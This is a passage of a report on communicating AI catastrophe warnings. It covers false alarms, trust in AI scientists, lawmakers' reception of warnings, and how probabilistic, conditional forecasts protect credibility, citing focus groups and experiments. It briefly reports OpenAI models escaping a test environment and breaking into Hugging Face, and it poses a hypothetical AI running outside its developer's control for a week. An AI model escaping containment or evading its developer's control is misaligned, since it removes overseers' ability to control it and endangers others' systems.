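People who warn about AI usually want the public to support a law, which takes less effort than boarding up a house. Women who needed only extra images after a false-positive mammogram came back almost as often as women with normal results, so a false alarm that requires this little of the public should do little harm. It would do more harm with a company that had delayed a product, or a government that had passed a strict law and seen other countries go ahead, because they would remember the expense, as the estate agents of Mammoth Lakes did.

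People may also support AI safety laws without believing warnings of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans recorded their reactions to scripted messages as they listened. In the first round, participants backed six safety measures, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, people could dismiss warnings of extinction after a run of false alarms and still support safety tests.

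The script in that round gave warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that such warnings could be honest, and that they could backfire on the companies if voters demand regulation. But listeners can't see the motive. When Hubinger gave his estimate in September, many people took it for a blunder or for "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

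Research on other risks suggests that this suspicion is normal. Weber, Lee and Kosson (2026), in *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, reviewed 69 studies and concluded that openness and shared values build trust more than claims of expertise alone. They also note that people tend to find academics and public institutions more credible than private companies and lobbyists. But only five of the studies were experiments, and 33 were one-off surveys, which can't show what caused the trust.

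Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to rate scientists' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 and scientists in general scored 3.56. AI scientists had scored 2.99 a year earlier, so trust in them barely changed as the warnings continued. Their lowest score, 2.33, was on unintended consequences, which suggests that some people distrust AI scientists because they share the warners' fears. The survey didn't separate the scientists who build AI from those who warn about it.

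### Politicians as listeners

So far, officials still seem to be listening to warnings about AI. They might be the first to tire of false alarms, because they have to pay for precautions and answer for them afterwards. Leticia García Martínez briefed British politicians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She asked them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that over 100 did, though several staffers and MPs had told her nobody would. The first ten or so were the hardest to persuade, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

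She was describing her own campaign, and most of these politicians were hearing the full argument for the first time. Her success therefore shows that a warning can spread, but it doesn't show how an MP will react to hearing it for the tenth year in a row. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of both parties also voiced fears about AI at a US congressional roundtable in April 2026, though some of those fears were about leaked government data and fake pornography.

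*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment in which researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as that of a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. According to the Living Library, stories raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the sender, and did as well as expert information. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar. The experiment tested how to get legislators' attention, but not how to keep it after a forecast fails.

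### Accidents people can see

People seem to forgive false alarms when they have recent proof that the danger is real, as Ukrainians and Israelis did with missile alerts. For AI, there is partial proof. Before its second round of focus groups, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe, which had sounded like fearmongering in the first round, now seemed plausible.

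This is the most direct evidence that an accident can make AI warnings more believable, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. García Martínez also thinks that visible harms, particularly deepfakes, and the pace of progress made politicians more receptive.

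The same accident could also reassure people. The break-in was a near miss if a more capable AI could have done far worse in the same circumstances. Tinsley and colleagues found that people take more risks after a near miss when they see it as a disaster that didn't happen. Engagious emphasized how close this one came to disaster, but a company could present it as proof that its engineers can clean up after an escape. If more escapes follow and nobody is badly hurt, people may become less afraid of them.

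### The advice and what supports it

People who worry about the experts' credibility tend to give them similar advice. Its support varies a good deal.

| Advice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| State probabilities | Experiments, mostly about other dangers |
| Give conditions as well as dates | Judgment |
| Say in advance what would count against the warning | Judgment, with some arithmetic behind it |
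| Keep present harms apart from catastrophe | Analogy, while experiments on AI messages give mixed support |
| Explain forecasts that lapse | Analogy |
| Let independent bodies give or check warnings | Analogy and opinion surveys |

### Numbers, ranges and vague words

LeClerc and Joslyn's students made better decisions when they saw a probability, but an AI expert also needs to know what happens to credibility after a forecast seems to fail. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this with an imaginary volcano in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In their first experiment, 291 people read an expert's forecast about whether lava would flow as far as 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some read that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both. Then they learned that the lava had gone that far. The expert lost credibility in every group, least when people had seen only the number and most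 when they had seen only the word.

*Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* tested both missed events and false alarms, and found that giving a numerical probability protected the forecaster's credibility only when an event forecast as unlikely happened anyway. When a "likely" event didn't happen, a number was no help. Wording can still matter after a false alarm. Jenkins and Harris (2018) showed 436 people flood forecasts that turned out wrong. When no flood came, experts who had said there was a "good chance" of one lost more credibility than those who had called it "not entirely definite". Readers in a pilot study had taken the phrases to mean 80% and 70%, so the implied odds alone probably don't explain the difference.

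Most AI experts who estimate the probability of a catastrophe give a low number. A decade without one should therefore do little damage to their credibility, but none of these experiments tested that case. The tornado research also suggests that people may do nothing when they hear that the risk is 10%. That doesn't seem to have happened in September 2026. Axios describes people outside the industry reacting to the 10% figure much as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety had given it before take-off.

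Experts should probably avoid vague hedging. In the experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, information seemed less trustworthy when it mentioned uncertainty without figures than when it gave a numerical range. But the psychologist Jon Krosnick, discussing research on climate forecasts, told Stanford News (2019) that scientists may gain credibility by giving a range of likely outcomes, then lose it by adding that nobody can quantify the full consequences. AI experts often have to add that caveat to be accurate.

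Ball complained that Hubinger's number seemed to come from nowhere, and turning it into a range wouldn't answer that complaint. An expert who says "between 5% and 20%" should also say what would have to go wrong and how likely each step is.

### One warning written two ways

Suppose a campaigner announces today that "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2028". A more careful version might read:

> We think there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 some company will have AI that can do the work of its own researchers. If that happens and no law requires outside safety tests, we think there is a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will kill at least 10,000 people in a single event. Under the same conditions, even if no such event occurs, we think there is an 80% chance that investigators will confirm by the end of 2028 that an AI system ran outside its developer's control for a week or more.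 If they don't, we will lower our estimate of the risk of such an event.

A sceptic puts the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 at 10%. If it arrives and no law requires tests, the sceptic sees a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe and, if there is none, a 20% chance of a week-long escape. Suppose there has been no catastrophe by January 2029. The table shows how far a listener should then shift the odds that the campaigner, rather than the sceptic, was right, taking "will" in the short warning to mean a 95% chance.

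| What has happened by January 2029 | After the short warning | After the careful warning |
|---|---|---|
| No company has such AI | Odds fall by 95% | Odds on the speed of progress fall by 56%; the danger is untested |
| Such AI exists, but a law required outside tests | Odds fall by 95% | Odds on the speed of progress rise sixfold; the danger is untested |
| Such AI exists, with no law and a week-long escape | Odds fall by 95% | Odds on the danger rise 3.6-fold |
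| Such AI exists, with no law and no such escape | Odds fall by 95% | Odds on the danger fall by 77% |

The last two figures come from multiplying the probabilities of the two observations. The campaigner gave an escape without a catastrophe a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8), which is about 3.6 times the sceptic's 20% (0.999 × 0.2).

After the short warning, the listener reaches the same verdict in all four cases, even if the danger was real and a law prevented it. The careful warning lets the listener tell a mistake about timing from a mistake about danger. It also tests the campaigner's view, because the campaigner expects a week-long escape and the sceptic doesn't. Another short break-out from a test environment wouldn't test that view, since one has already happened.

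A campaigner can also use conditions as excuses. If a weak law passed in 2027, the campaigner could say that the condition no longer held, so the forecast didn't count. Someone else should therefore decide whether the conditions were met, preferably someone both sides chose in advance. The careful version is also over a hundred words long, which is a serious drawback in politics.

### Present harms and catastrophe

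*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested the claim by critics such as Ball that talk of extinction is a distraction. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In two of the experiments, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

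So experts don't need to keep quiet about catastrophe to protect other causes. Whether the subject moves people to act is less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The test only ranked the messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked messages may have persuaded some people. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, and the survey took place in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's resignation.

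*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about real individuals harmed by AI raised concern more than statistics did. A future catastrophe has no victims to describe, so campaigners have good reason to start with present harms and then move on to catastrophe, as Engagious recommends after its focus groups.

That approach is risky because the subjects that move people most are often the ones they can check soonest. For instance, a campaigner who had predicted mass unemployment for 2026 to get people to listen to warnings about extinction would have damaged the credibility of both warnings. In Breznitz's shock experiments, a cancelled threat reduced fear of the next one more when the two were similar, which is some reason to keep the two kinds of warning distinct. An expert can discuss both in one speech and say clearly which harms have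 happened and which are forecasts.

### Explanations and independent checks

None of the few studies on explaining false alarms concerned AI. The best argument for explaining an AI forecast whose date has passed is that about a third of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees thought of a false alarm as a warning given without good reason. The expert can at least show what the reasons were, which of them failed, and whether the danger now looks smaller or just further off. Lifland and Kokotajlo did much of this when they graded *AI 2027*, before that year arrived. Critics can fairly complain about an expert who keeps moving the date without saying what went wrong.

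Warnings from independent sources could avoid the suspicion that falls on those from company executives. In a US survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents ranked AI companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. This is only indirect evidence about whose warnings people would believe, because the question was about who should decide. The institute is also not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

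Independence doesn't guarantee trust, as the World Health Organization learned after the 2009 pandemic and the US Geological Survey at Mammoth Lakes. A more promising idea is Shapiro and Cohen's proposal that governments and companies agree in advance on what evidence would justify which precautions. An outside body could then announce that an AI system had reached an agreed threshold, and nobody would have to rely on the body's opinion about extinction.

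### The case against hedging

Some campaigners reject much of this advice. In online discussions among people worried about AI, they argue that hedging every message makes urgent political action very hard to get, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts, who matter less now than voters and politicians. One adds that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change have kept the public's attention for decades, although the worst outcomes they warned of haven't happened.

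Some evidence supports giving confident warnings. Rode and Fischbeck found that climate forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people often take confidence as a sign of expertise, though this backfires once they can check how accurate the speaker was. If a confident warning gives no date, people may never be able to check it. The examples of successful movements are less persuasive, because people forget the movements that lost their audiences. Campaigners on nuclear weapons and climate change also never had to rely on forecasts alone, because people could see that the weapons existed and that temperatures were rising.

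Politicians will sign a blunt warning, as ControlAI's statement shows. It mentions extinction and says that superintelligence would endanger national security, but it gives no date, so no deadline can pass and prove it false. García Martínez also advises campaigners to aim for competence over confidence, since people who sound sure are often wrong. It seems safer to be blunt about how bad the danger is than to be certain about when it will arrive. Someone who says "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2028" is claiming certainty about both the event and the date.

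The careful version could also be much shorter. A politician might say, "If companies build AI that can replace their own researchers before anyone can test it properly, I think there's a one in ten chance of disaster." That keeps the condition and the probability and leaves the rest for a written report. Nobody knows whether it would move a legislator as much as the short warning would, but researchers could find out at little expense by emailing the two versions to randomly chosen offices. They would have to write to the same offices again in 2029 to learn which version had reduced trust in its sender more.
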